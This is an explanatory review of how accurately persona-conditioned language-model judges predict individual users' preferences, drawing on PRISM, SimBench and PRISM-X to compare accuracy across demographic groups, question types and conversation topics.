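# Which users and conversation topics persona-conditioned language-model judges predict worst

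## How a persona-conditioned judge works and how its errors are measured

A persona-conditioned judge is a language model that receives a description of a real person and predicts which of several answers that person would prefer, or what rating they would give a text. Researchers use these judges to test chatbots that adapt to their users, because querying a model costs far less than recruiting users. Social scientists use a similar technique to fill in survey answers that nobody collected. In both cases, the predictions are useful only if they match what the person would have said, and they are more accurate for some people and questions than for others.

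Simulated users and digital twins, which are similar to persona-conditioned judges, also appear often in this literature. A simulated user is a language model that plays a person for a whole conversation, writing the person's messages as well as judging the replies. A digital twin is a simulated respondent built from the many survey answers one real person has already given.

### How the underlying models learn

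Language models are trained in stages. In pretraining, a model processes a vast amount of text and adjusts its parameters to predict each next word. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably follow requests. Instruction tuning trains it further on requests paired with suitable answers. Preference tuning then uses records of which of two answers raters preferred. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard version, in which a separate "reward model" is trained to predict the raters' choices and developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Another method, direct preference optimisation, trains the language model directly on the pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a reward model. Here, an "instruction-tuned model" is one that has been through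 instruction tuning and usually preference tuning as well.

A group of people can therefore be underrepresented in the pretraining text or among the raters whose preferences shaped the model. Judges may predict such groups worst, but testing this requires a fair way to compare errors across groups, which is harder to find than it seems.

### The judging procedure

Dong, Hu and Collier (2024) used a simple form of this procedure in *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*. For each judgment, they gave the model a person's age, sex, race, country of birth, country of residence, employment, education, marital status and religion, along with a question that person had asked a chatbot and two of the replies. They asked the model to pick the reply the person would most likely prefer and to state its certainty from 1 to 100. They shuffled the order of the two replies because models tend to favour an answer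 for its position. They also removed replies written by the judging model, and refusals, which people generally score lower regardless of their background. They treated pairs that the person had scored within 10 points of each other as ties and left them out of the main test.

An invented case shows what one judgment looks like.

| Element | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Profile | Woman, 58, born and living in Chile, married, Catholic, full-time schoolteacher with a university degree |
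| Her question | Should an adult son who moves back home pay rent? |
| Answer A | Sets out reasons for and against, and leaves the decision to her |
| Answer B | Recommends a small monthly contribution and suggests how to raise the subject |
| Judge's prediction | B, with a certainty of 65 |
| Her own ratings | A: 81 out of 100; B: 58 out of 100 |

If the judge predicts that a user will prefer answer B and she prefers A, the prediction counts as a miss. Accuracy is the share of predictions that match the user's choice. With two answers, random guessing would be right 50% of the time on average.

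A more demanding comparison is with an unconditioned judge, which is the same model given no description of the person. On real choices between chatbot replies, Dong and colleagues measured 72.8% accuracy with the profile and 68.5% without it. (Their table attributes both figures to Command R+, though the first matches their main result for GPT-4.) They attribute the small gain, about four points, to large differences in quality between the replies, which often make the better one obvious whoever is asking. People who like what most people like are therefore easy to predict without a profile, and people who depart from the common view are harder to predict.

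Besides demographics, profiles can include a self-description, a record of past choices or a life story. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each and had a model predict their answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire. The model predicted survey answers rather than choices between replies. Demographics alone gave 60.4% accuracy, barely above the 59.3% that comes from giving everyone the sample's most common answer. A short self-written paragraph did no better, at 59.7%. The interview transcript raised accuracy to 69.4%, and the transcript together with other survey answers raised it to 72.8%. A poor prediction may therefore result as much from too little information in the profile as from a weak model.

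### The PRISM dataset

Much of the evidence on chatbot replies comes from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), collected in late 2023. It recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries and living in 38, through Prolific, a website for paid online research. In a survey, participants first gave their demographics and experience with chatbots, briefly described their values, and said in their own words how an AI system should behave. Most then held conversations with some of 21 language models. Each opening message received up to four replies from different models, and the participant rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 without displaying it. The dataset contains 8,011 conversations and 68,371 rated replies. Anyone can test a judge against PRISM without going back to the participants, by treating the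 higher-rated of two replies as the participant's choice.

The design called for six conversations each, two of every type:

- In unguided conversations, people could talk about anything.
- In values-guided conversations, they chose something important to them or representative of their values, such as work, religion, family or politics.
- In controversy-guided conversations, they chose something on which people in their community, culture or country would disagree.

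The values and controversy instructions produced many value-laden prompts, meaning prompts about morals, politics, religion or personal priorities on which informed people disagree. But the instruction doesn't reliably show whether a conversation is value-laden, because an unguided conversation can turn to abortion and one held under the controversy instruction can be about football.

PRISM is broader than earlier collections of its kind but does not represent the world's population. Of the participants, 64.6% were White, 59.1% were native English speakers, and 42% were born in the United States or the United Kingdom. Only 60 were born in Asia, and 91 of the 118 born in Africa came from South Africa. The sample included 31 Muslims. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that it skews towards White, Western and educated people. Participants had to be fluent in English, and about 99% of the text is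 in English, so a judge's accuracy on PRISM is weak evidence of how well it would predict people who speak no English. The replies also differ from much of what chatbots write now, because the models date from 2023 and were instructed to keep each reply within 50 words.

### Accuracy for individuals and accuracy for groups

Individual-level accuracy is how often the prediction matches what a particular person chose. *Pay What LLM Wants* (2025), which simulated an economics experiment, measures it in the usual way, as the proportion of participants' responses that the model matched exactly. Group-level accuracy is how closely the spread of predicted answers matches the spread of actual answers within a group. A model can match a group's spread exactly and still predict every individual's answer wrong.

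Suppose 70 of 100 people prefer a long reply and 30 prefer a short one. A judge that predicts "long" for everyone is right about 70 people, but its predicted split is 100 to 0. A second judge that predicts "long" for 70 people picked at random and "short" for the rest matches the actual split, but is right about only 58 people on average (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58). The first judge is more accurate at the individual level and the second at the group level, although neither uses any information about particular people.

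In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) studied four collections of survey and experiment answers and found that a model can track the average answer to each question while predicting little about how individuals differ from it. In one collection of 133 questions, the model's average answers had a correlation of 0.774 with the human averages. After they subtracted the human average from every answer, the model's predictions accounted for only 4.4% of the remaining variation between people. That figure fell almost to zero when they reassigned the predictions to other participants, so the profiles carried some information about individuals, but not much. In all four collections, predicting each person's answer from the average of the other participants' answers was more accurate than using the model's predictions, by 1.1 to 2.9 points on 100-point scales.

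Improving one kind of accuracy can reduce the other. Ahn and colleagues found that after a model was trained on participants' earlier answers, the typical spread of its predictions rose from 63% to 93% of the human spread, but its ability to predict how a given person would differ from the average on a given question fell by more than half. *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) reports a similar case, in which a fuller profile brought the predicted spread closer to the truth but lowered individual accuracy. *Mind the Gaps* (2026) cites the opposite imbalance in digital twins that reached 87.7% of the human ceiling for individual answers but varied much less than the people they represented. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that when simulated copies of PRISM participants chose between chatbots, they reproduced the overall ranking of the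 models but did far worse on any one person's ranking.

Individual-level accuracy is the more direct measure of whom judges predict worst, but it also depends on how much the members of a group agree. If 90% of one group prefer the same reply, a judge that always predicts the majority choice scores 90% there. In a group that splits 55 to 45, it scores 55%. The judge identifies the majority choice correctly in both groups, so the 35-point difference comes entirely from how much their members agree.

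### Why a raw accuracy gap can mislead

An accuracy gap is the difference in accuracy between two groups of people or two kinds of question. Even a gap in individual-level accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that the judge serves one group worse, because groups also differ in how predictable their members are, what they talk about and how many of them are in the study.

People sometimes rate the same exchange differently, which limits how well a judge can predict their ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM for near-identical exchanges that the same person had rated more than once, and in 136 of 683 pairs the two scores differed by at least 15 points. One participant gave the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions, and no judge can predict all three from a fixed profile. Researchers therefore estimate a self-consistency ceiling, which is how well a person's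 own repeated or differently asked judgments agree, and use it as a practical upper limit. Park and colleagues gave participants the same survey questions two weeks apart and found 79.5% agreement. Their best prompted simulation reached 72.8%, which is 27.2 points below perfect agreement but only 6.7 points below that ceiling. A ceiling can also be estimated from a single session. In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues did this by comparing each person's ratings of four models with the same person's ranking of them.

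As an example, suppose two groups of people choose between pairs of replies. Everyone has a settled preference, but people in the steady group report it 90% of the time and people in the variable group report it 80% of the time. Their misreports are independent from one occasion to the next. A judge identifies the settled preference correctly in 80% of cases in both groups.

| | Steady group | Variable group |
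|---|---|---|
| Judge identifies the settled preference | 80% | 80% |
| Measured accuracy of the judge | 74% | 68% |
| Accuracy of a perfect judge | 90% | 80% |
| People's agreement with their own earlier choice | 82% | 68% |

The judge's prediction matches a person's answer when both reflect the settled preference or both miss it, which for the steady group gives 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%. The six-point gap between the groups comes entirely from people's own variability. Dividing accuracy by self-agreement is a common way to correct for this, but it overcorrects here. The judge would score 90% of the self-agreement ceiling in the steady group and 100% in the variable one, despite missing one settled preference in five in each. This happens because human variability affects both answers in a self-agreement measure but only one side of a comparison with the judge, so self-agreement is a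 useful guide to the judge's maximum accuracy but not a hard limit.

It is unclear whether real groups differ this much. In the survey data of Park and colleagues, the most and least self-consistent groups differed by 5.2 points when people were grouped by political ideology, 3.9 by income and 3.5 by education. In ratings of how harmful prompts are, Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic and ideological traits explained little or none of the variation in consistency. Ceilings probably need to be measured separately for each task. People's inconsistency also doesn't account for most of a judge's errors. Using survey answers that people gave twice, Ahn and colleagues estimated that 61% of the variation in how individuals departed from the average was stable, and the model captured only about 9% of that stable part.

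Differences in topic alone can produce an accuracy gap between groups. If a judge scores 75% on neutral prompts and 60% on value-laden ones for everyone, its accuracy will be 72% for a group whose prompts are one-fifth value-laden and 66% for a group whose prompts are three-fifths value-laden. In the original PRISM conversations, Kirk and colleagues found that groups raised different topics even after allowing for conversation type. Women and non-binary people raised gender and LGBTQ+ issues more than men did, older people discussed elections and travel more than younger people, and participants from every other region asked about abortion less often than Americans. The quota of two conversations per type evens out the broad mix but not the subjects within each type. A cleaner test compares people on the same prompt. PRISM allows this in places, such as when seven religious and seven non-religious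 participants asked, in effect, whether God exists, but fourteen people are too few to settle much.

The last difficulty is small sample size, which is often the worst problem for minorities. The usual 95% margin of error for an accuracy *p* measured on *n* independent judgments is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). At 70% accuracy, the margin is about 16 points either way with 30 judgments, 9 points with 100 and 3 points with 1,000. A group with 30 judgments could therefore show 60% accuracy and a group with 1,000 could show 70%, even if the judge were equally accurate for both. Taking several judgments from each person helps less than the formula suggests, because one person's judgments tend to resemble each other. Six judgments from each of the 31 Muslims in PRISM would give a margin of about 7 points if all 186 judgments were independent, but in practice the margin would be wider.

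Searching for the worst-predicted group makes the problem more severe, because the lowest score is likely to be low partly by chance. If a judge's true accuracy is 70% in each of ten groups and a study has 30 judgments from each, the lowest measured accuracy will be about 57% on average. A low score in a small group therefore needs support from a second dataset or a test that accounts for the number of groups compared.

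## Accuracy by type of question in a four-dataset test and a twenty-dataset benchmark

Types of question are easier to compare than small groups of people, because a study can collect hundreds of judgments on each type. Dong and colleagues compared question types using four datasets in the first direct test of persona-conditioned judges. Earlier checks had covered only simple role-play, such as telling a model to answer as a doctor. The preprint appeared in June 2024, so the models are now old: GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B, Command R+ and the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, which was labelled GPT-4.

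### Four tasks, from Reddit posts to empathy essays

Only the PRISM task involved choices between chatbot replies. In the survey task, the judge predicted answers from OpinionQA, a collection of American survey data that other researchers built to find which groups' opinions language models represent poorly. Dong and colleagues chose one two-option question from each of 15 topics and sampled 200 people's answers to each question.

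In the other two tasks, the judge had to pick the text that a given person wrote. Empathic Conversations contains short essays that people wrote in response to upsetting news articles, and the judge chose between two of them. Personal Reddit contains posts along with facts about their writers, such as age, occupation and country, and the judge had to match a text to one of these profiles.

The table gives GPT-4o's accuracy on each task, where chance is 50%. (The doubt about which model produced the PRISM figure without a profile applies to the whole last column.)

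| Dataset | What the judge had to identify | With profile | Without profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal Reddit | The text the person wrote | 94.6% | Not tested |
| PRISM | The chatbot reply the person rated higher | 72.8% | 68.5% |
| OpinionQA | The person's survey answer | 63.5% | 57.5% |
| Empathic Conversations | The essay the person wrote | 59.1% | 49.8% |

The tasks ranked in the same order of difficulty for all four models. Personal Reddit is easy because the right answer often restates the profile. If a profile mentions a love of the outdoors and one of the two texts is about hiking, the judge only has to match them. The dataset was designed to test whether models can infer personal facts from posts, so the posts are full of clues. Someone who remembers watching *Twin Peaks* after school, for instance, is probably in their late forties. A score of 94.6% therefore shows that the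 model can read closely, but not that it can predict what people prefer.

The empathy task is hard for the opposite reason. The articles were mostly very negative, and people with quite different profiles responded to them in similar ways. The 59.1% accuracy is based on about 500 judgments, so its margin of error is about four points either way. The survey result is based on about 3,000 judgments but only 15 questions, so different questions could have changed it noticeably.

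A profile can help even when accuracy is low. It added about nine points on the empathy essays and six on the survey questions, but only four on PRISM, where accuracy was higher because one reply is often plainly better. The other two tasks have no plainly better answer, so nearly all accuracy above chance has to come from the profile or from knowing what most people think.

### Profiles that say nothing relevant to the question

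Dong and colleagues attribute much of the error to profiles that are irrelevant to the question. Knowing that someone is a doctor, for example, reveals little about what they like to drink. The researchers tested this by shortening the profiles. GPT-4o's accuracy on the survey questions fell to 61.2% when the profile contained only education, location and ethnicity, and to 58.1% with education alone, about the same as with no profile.

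In the same test on PRISM, education alone produced 59.8% accuracy, below the 68.5% for no profile. In the preprint by Dong and colleagues, religion alone produced 72.7%, as good as the full profile. It is hard to see why one irrelevant detail would lower accuracy by about nine points and another would not lower it, so the PRISM figures are weak evidence about which details matter.

A comparison with human guessers supports the diagnosis better. Dong and colleagues recruited 30 Americans to read the same kind of profile and predict survey answers, with three people judging each of 300 items. Their majority vote was right 63.3% of the time, against 62.3% for GPT-4o, a difference of three items. Individual guessers were right 59.6% of the time, and any two of them agreed on about 60% of items. If the profiles had contained strong clues that the model overlooked, human readers should have found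 some of them. Still, 63% isn't necessarily a ceiling, because people with better information might do better, as Park and colleagues' model did when it had interview transcripts.

Other work also suggests that demographics carry little information about individual judgments. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) cites Hu and Collier's finding that gender, age, education and similar variables explained only a small share of the differences between annotators, though the effect was consistent across tasks. *Drift* (2025) points out that the values people state in their PRISM profiles may not be the ones they apply when they rate replies.

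When a profile is uninformative, the sensible course is to predict the most common answer. Models tend instead to read too much into the profile. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, tested four models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on individual answers to two surveys. They compared the models with a lookup table that returned the most common answer among real people with the same demographics. On American social attitudes, the models at best tied with the table. On values questions from 63 countries, every model was 11 to 22 points less accurate than the baseline. (The table does have an advantage, since it needs real answers to the same questions from other people.)

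The models erred by exaggerating how strongly group membership predicts people's answers. Political leaning explained about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' real confidence in banks, but up to about 67% of the variation in the simulated answers. Chen and colleagues found similar exaggeration for nearly every combination of question and group, and the larger models were at least as prone to it as the smallest.

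More recent models have not fixed this. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) gave GPT-6.1-Sol demographic profiles that included party and ideology. The gap in opinion between the simulated parties was 2.2 times the real gap, and the spread of opinion within each party was only 41% of the real spread. A judge that relies this heavily on party will tend to mispredict people whose views are unusual for their party.

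Newer judges also do poorly at predicting how people rate chatbot replies. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) compared model scores for personalised replies with human ratings, and even the stronger judges, such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, reached a rank correlation of only about 0.3. That test is less direct, because trained annotators supplied the ratings and agreed only moderately with one another.

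### What a confidence filter keeps and discards

Dong and colleagues proposed keeping only the judgments about which the model was confident. They set the threshold at a stated certainty of 80 out of 100. On PRISM, GPT-4o was right in 90.8% of the high-certainty cases and 70.3% of the rest. However, only 120 of 991 cases passed the threshold, which gives the higher figure a margin of error of about five points. (The table lists 108 correct answers out of 120, which would be 90.0%; 109 would fit both the printed percentage and the overall accuracy.)

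The filter worked less well elsewhere. On the survey questions, 480 of 3,015 judgments passed, with about 80% accuracy. On the empathy essays, only 4 of 506 passed. The threshold's effect also varied by model. About three-quarters of Llama 3's PRISM judgments passed, but only 75.3% of those were correct, while just two of Command R+'s 3,015 survey judgments passed. GPT-3.5's high-certainty survey predictions were slightly less accurate than its others. Anyone who uses such a filter therefore has to check the threshold for each model and task against real people's choices, the data the judge was supposed to replace.

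High certainty may not mean that the profile was informative. In the preprint by Dong and colleagues, the judge made 92 high-certainty judgments when the PRISM profile contained only religion, and 88% of them were correct. This could be because the judge was mostly certain about pairs in which one reply was plainly better. The published version suggests instead that certainty does depend on the profile, since it reports no high-certainty judgments when the profile contained only education.

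The filter could also remove a larger share of some groups' cases than of others'. Suppose a test has 900 judgments from a large group and 100 from a small one, and the judge passes the threshold in 20% of the large group's cases and 5% of the small group's. The filter keeps 180 judgments from the large group and 5 from the small one, so the small group's share of the test drops from 10% to under 3%. Accuracy would improve, but it would be measured almost entirely on the large group.

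Whether this happens in practice is unknown. Dong and colleagues do not break the discarded cases down by age, religion, race or country, and nobody appears to have reported such a breakdown for a persona-conditioned judge. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) found that, in other prediction systems, letting a model abstain when its confidence is low can widen accuracy gaps between groups, even as average accuracy rises. The gaps were less likely to widen when the model was equally accurate for all groups before it could abstain.

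A model's confidence can be less reliable for some groups than for others. *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) examined a conventional machine-learning model that predicted survey answers. The model's average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 1.7 points for Asian and other respondents with some college education, but by 11.6 points for Hispanic college graduates, so a single confidence threshold would treat the two groups differently. A language-model judge could have a similar problem if it is most certain about people who fit a familiar type and is wrong about those among them who think differently.

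### SimBench and its scores

Four datasets are too few to tell whether the kind of question or some other feature of a dataset makes prediction hard. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets and tests 45 models. It measures group-level accuracy by giving a model a short description of a group and having it predict what share of the group's members chose each answer. The benchmark does not include choices between chatbot replies.

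The datasets include opinion surveys, personality questionnaires, gambles, moral dilemmas, factual questions and ratings of jokes. The participants come from more than 130 countries, but all the questions are in English. One part of the benchmark has 7,167 questions about broad populations, such as American workers on an online job platform. The other draws 6,343 test cases about narrower groups, such as people aged 30 to 49, from five large surveys.

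The score uses total variation distance (TVD), which is the share of answers that a prediction puts in the wrong place. If *P* is the real spread of answers, *Q* the predicted spread and *U* an even split across the options, the score is

S = 100 × (1 − TVD(*P*, *Q*) / TVD(*P*, *U*)).

A perfect prediction scores 100 and an even split scores 0. In the earlier group, where 70 of 100 people prefer a long reply, an even split misplaces 20% of the answers. A prediction of 80 to 20 misplaces 10% and scores 50. A prediction that everyone prefers the long reply misplaces 30% and scores −50, even though it would be right about 70 of the 100 individuals. For the published scores, Hu and colleagues divide by the average distance across a dataset, because using each question's own distance would mean dividing by zero when the answers are evenly divided.

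Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest score, 40.8, followed by GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 at about 34.5. Most models scored below 20, and ten scored below zero. Larger models generally did better, but extra reasoning before answering did not help. Giving Claude 3.7 Sonnet a reasoning budget and prompting GPT-4.1 to reason step by step each lowered the model's score by about one point.

Scores depended heavily on the task. The best models scored highest on ordinary survey questions about opinions and on self-descriptions, reaching about 60 on OpinionQA. They did worse when people had to make a choice, as in gambles and moral dilemmas. On questionnaires about manipulativeness and conspiracy beliefs, and on ratings of jokes, they often did worse than predicting an even split.

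Hu and colleagues suggest that safety training discourages models from expressing disreputable views. GPT-4.1 does not fit that explanation well, since it scored 61.9 on a questionnaire about right-wing authoritarianism. The results on joke ratings may have a simpler cause, which is that the dataset contains no demographic information, so the prompt identifies the raters only as users of a joke website.

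### Questions on which people agree or divide

The SimBench result most useful for understanding persona-conditioned judges is that instruction tuning helps less as people disagree more. Hu and colleagues compared 13 base models with their instruction-tuned versions and measured disagreement with normalised entropy, which is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and 1 when the answers split evenly. On questions with near-consensus, instruction tuning raised the score by up to 40 points. The benefit shrank steadily as disagreement grew and disappeared at an entropy of about 0.8, which corresponds to a split of roughly 76 to 24 on a two-option question. Above that level, instruction tuning lowered the score.

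The proposed explanation is that pretraining rewards a model for giving some probability to every continuation people write, while preference tuning rewards it for concentrating on the answer that scores best, so minority answers receive too little weight. A statistical decomposition fits this explanation. It splits the average 4.7-point increase in scores from instruction tuning into a gain of 6.5 points, probably from following the task better, and a loss of 1.7 points from narrower predictions.

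Part of the difference between base and instruction-tuned models may come from how Hu and colleagues collected the predictions. They used the method that suited each type, reading the base models' predictions from the probabilities of the answer letters and asking the instruction-tuned models to write out percentages. Also, any model that spreads its predictions across the answers will score well on questions that divide people evenly, even if it has learned nothing about those people.

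Even so, the result matters for judges of individuals, which are usually instruction-tuned. Predicting the majority answer fails most often on divided questions, and a model that overestimates agreement will tend to mispredict the answers of people in the minority.

The strongest current models show a similar tendency. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) compared simulated and real results from social-science experiments. GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash exaggerated the experiments' effects more than the smaller Qwen3.6-35B-A3B did. In one experiment, each of the three had a pair of conditions in which its simulated participants' answers did not vary. Chiron, a model trained on human behaviour, matched the real spread of answers more closely than any of them.

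Opinion surveys again look easier. In *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026), Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 misplaced about 6% of answers on European opinion surveys after seeing a few examples. The best SimBench model had misplaced about 18% in its tests on narrower groups. The questions and prompts differ, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from better models. The two Claude models still got the direction of differences between groups wrong about one time in five.

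### How much accuracy falls for each kind of group

SimBench also shows what happens when the prompt specifies a demographic group. Hu and colleagues compared five leading models' scores for the general population with their scores for a particular group on the same question. Every model did worse on the groups, by between 1.3 and 4.6 points on average. The attribute that defined the group made a larger difference:

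| Attribute that defined the group | Change in score (95% margin) |
|---|---|
| Religiosity or religious practice | −9.9 (±1.6) |
| Political affiliation or ideology | −5.0 (±1.3) |
| Religious affiliation | −4.8 (±1.2) |
| Income or social standing | −4.5 (±1.2) |
| Urban or rural home | −3.2 (±0.8) |
| Employment status | −3.0 (±0.8) |
| Education | −2.6 (±1.0) |
| Marital status | −1.8 (±0.9) |
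| Age | −1.5 (±0.9) |
| Gender | −1.2 (±0.7) |

Religious practice clearly differs from the other attributes, but politics, religious affiliation and income are too close to rank. The figures average over all the groups within an attribute, so we can't tell from them whether models predict devout people worse than people who never attend services. The breakdown also omits race and nationality. Hu and colleagues chose questions on which groups differ most, so the losses on ordinary questions are probably smaller.

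### Factual, creative and value-laden prompts

No study appears to have tested persona-conditioned judges on factual, creative and value-laden prompts from the same users and reported individual-level accuracy for each type of prompt. The available evidence comes from comparing datasets that also differ in their participants, answer formats and profiles.

SimBench comes closest to covering all three kinds, though only at the group level. Hu and colleagues ran a regression that compared its datasets with an African opinion survey, adjusting for the model and for how much people disagreed. The predicted answers were further from the real ones for joke ratings than for the survey, by 0.11 in TVD. They were closer for both sets of factual questions, by 0.11 and 0.02, and for both sets of moral dilemmas, by 0.04 and 0.17. Joke ratings were therefore the hardest of these to predict, while the results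 for factual and moral questions overlapped. However, predicting a group's answers to a factual question means predicting its mistakes, which is a different task from predicting which of two factual replies a user would prefer.

Preferences about creative writing also seem hard to predict. In *Beyond Correctness* (2025), language models used as unconditioned judges matched human preferences between pieces of creative writing only 53.9% of the time on average, and reward models averaged 58.2%. An unconditioned judge scored 68.5% on PRISM, but the pairs in the two datasets were selected differently, so the 15-point difference can't be attributed to creativity alone.

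Learning from a person's earlier judgments may help. In *Curiosity-Driven LLM-as-a-judge for Personalized Creative Judgment*, Bannihatti Kumar, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict how individual experts would assess stories, and their method did better than standard fine-tuning. They did not compare stories with factual or value-laden material.

Accuracy varies even among value-laden questions. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, gave GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two other models 101 questions about values. Naming a country brought the models' answers closer to those of its people mainly on religiosity, gender roles and the material aspects of work. Questions about democracy and trust in institutions remained difficult. This test was also at the group level.

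The user's own values may also affect accuracy. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) reports that models adapted their replies better to people who put care and tolerance first than to people who valued power and achievement. That study measured the replies that models wrote, not a judge's predictions, and its automatic evaluator may have given lower scores to replies that expressed the values of power and achievement.

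PRISM has many value-laden conversations, but the replies its users chose between may not differ in their values, which limits its use for this question. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and tested 21 models on the same everyday prompts. People's preferences varied widely, but the models nearly always favoured secular values and self-expression over tradition and security. A grieving user who would prefer a reply that draws on religious faith may find only secular ones to choose from. The user would then choose by tone or length, and a profile listing their religion would do little to help a judge predict the choice. The study also found that standard training methods could not learn these differences in values from PRISM's replies.

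To get around this, Zhang and colleagues built the Community Alignment dataset, in which a model writes four deliberately different replies to each prompt. It contains 233,319 comparisons from people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 sets of replies, so researchers can test a judge on different users who saw the same prompt.

Those prompts can be sorted by kind. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) labelled 10,964 examples from Community Alignment and found factual content in 59.4% of them, compared with 91.7% in HH-RLHF, an older preference dataset. Community Alignment had a larger share of moral, interpersonal and self-perception content. However, the labels overlap, and the study used them to test whether people prefer agreeable replies, not how well a judge predicts each person's choice. The nearest evidence comparing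 topics among the same users is PRISM-X, in which people and their simulated copies judged chatbots on four topics.

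## How PRISM-X compared 530 people with simulated copies on four topics

PRISM-X comes closest to testing whether the same users are harder to predict on some topics than on others. In September 2025, about 22 months after the original PRISM study, 530 of its 1,500 participants returned. They were born in 52 countries and lived in 32. Each participant held four conversations, one per topic. Three reused the original study's unguided, values and controversy instructions, and the fourth was about emotional wellbeing. In each conversation, participants sent an opening message to four models at once, chatted with them for two minutes without knowing which was which, and ranked them from best to worst.

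All four models came from the Llama family. One was a generic model, and another had extra preference tuning on the pooled PRISM ratings. A third had similar tuning plus a small set of learned parameters for each user. The fourth received a description of the user in its instructions. People ranked the individually tuned model first, followed by the pooled one, the generic one and the one with the description. They preferred the individually tuned model to the pooled one only about 51% of the time.

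PRISM-X then gave GPT-4o each participant's demographics, self-described values and written wishes for how an AI system should behave, and used it in two roles. As a persona-conditioned judge, GPT-4o read the participant's own four transcripts and ranked the models. As a simulated user, it received only the topic instruction, held its own conversations with the four models, and then ranked them. The simulated user's task is harder because it may raise a subject the person never would and so receive quite different replies.

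The comparison covers 1,855 rankings from 497 people, after the team excluded conversations in which a model failed to reply. Newer models and methods may do better, since GPT-4o dates from 2024 and the team describes the method as widely used but fairly naive.

### Kendall's tau and the main results

Kendall's tau (τ) measures how well two rankings agree. Four models form six pairs. If *C* is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order and *D* is the number they put in opposite orders, then

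τ = (*C* − *D*) / 6.

Identical rankings score 1, reversed rankings score −1, and random guessing averages 0. For example, a person might rank four models A, B, C, D while the judge predicts A, C, D, B.

| Pair | Person prefers | Judge predicts | Same order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | A | Yes |
| A and C | A | A | Yes |
| A and D | A | A | Yes |
| B and C | B | C | No |
| B and D | B | D | No |
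| C and D | C | C | Yes |

Four pairs agree and two disagree, so τ is (4 − 2)/6, or 0.33. The judge also correctly predicted the person's favourite, which counts as a hit for top-choice accuracy, the other measure in PRISM-X.

The share of pairs in the right order is (1 + τ)/2, where τ is the average. The table includes this share because it is easier to compare with the two-reply tests described earlier.

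| Source of the ranking | Average τ | Pairs in the right order | Favourite identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0 | 50% | 25% |
| Simulated user | 0.11 | About 56% | 32.3% |
| Persona-conditioned judge | 0.22 | 61% | 40.1% |
| The person's own ratings | 0.57 | About 79% | 68.8% |

The last row is the self-consistency ceiling, which compares people's rankings with the ratings they gave the same models. People gave both in the same sitting, so the ceiling doesn't account for changes of mind from week to week. Even so, they contradicted their first choice almost a third of the time. The judge covered about 39% of the distance from random guessing to the ceiling, and the simulated user about 19%.

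The simulated user's 32.3% accuracy is only slightly better than what naming the individually tuned model for everyone would have achieved, since people ranked that model first about 31% of the time. PRISM-X did not include a judge without the profile, so it is also unclear how much the profile contributed.

The judge's 61% is well below the 72.8% that Dong and colleagues reported on the original PRISM replies. Their test excluded near-ties and compared 21 models of very uneven quality, while PRISM-X kept every pair and compared four closely related models.

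The simulations did far better on the overall ranking. PRISM-X estimated each model's overall popularity from the human rankings and again from the simulated ones. The two sets of estimates correlated at 0.99 for the judge and 0.98 for the simulated user. The simulated user recovered the human order exactly, while the judge swapped the top two models. A correlation across only four models is a weak test, though. Errors about individuals largely cancel when averaged over 1,855 rankings, so a developer can use a simulation to learn which model is more popular, but not who prefers it.

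### Topic made little difference

PRISM-X tested whether τ varied by topic, and included a version in which the simulated user started from the participant's own opening message. The first row of the table gives the average τ for unguided conversations, and the other rows show how much higher or lower τ was on each topic.

| Topic | Judge reading human transcripts | Simulated user with its own opening | Simulated user with the person's opening |
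|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided (average τ) | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Values | +0.01 | **+0.11** | +0.01 |
| Emotional wellbeing | +0.03 | **+0.08** | +0.03 |
| Controversy | 0.00 | +0.04 | 0.00 |

Only the two differences in bold were statistically significant. The margins of error are about ±0.06, or three percentage points in the share of correctly ordered pairs, so the judge probably isn't much worse on controversial topics. For the simulated user, the significant differences are contrary to the expectation that value-laden topics are hardest. The simulated user ordered about 53% of pairs correctly in unguided conversations and 58% in values conversations.

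I would not conclude that values make people easier to predict.

 

The emotional-wellbeing result would not be statistically significant after a standard correction for the table's nine comparisons. Both advantages also nearly disappeared when the simulated user began with the person's own message, which suggests that they depended on the subjects GPT-4o chose. One possible reason is that the profile includes a statement of the person's values, which gives the simulated user something relevant to talk about, but it is not obvious why that would help it rank the models.

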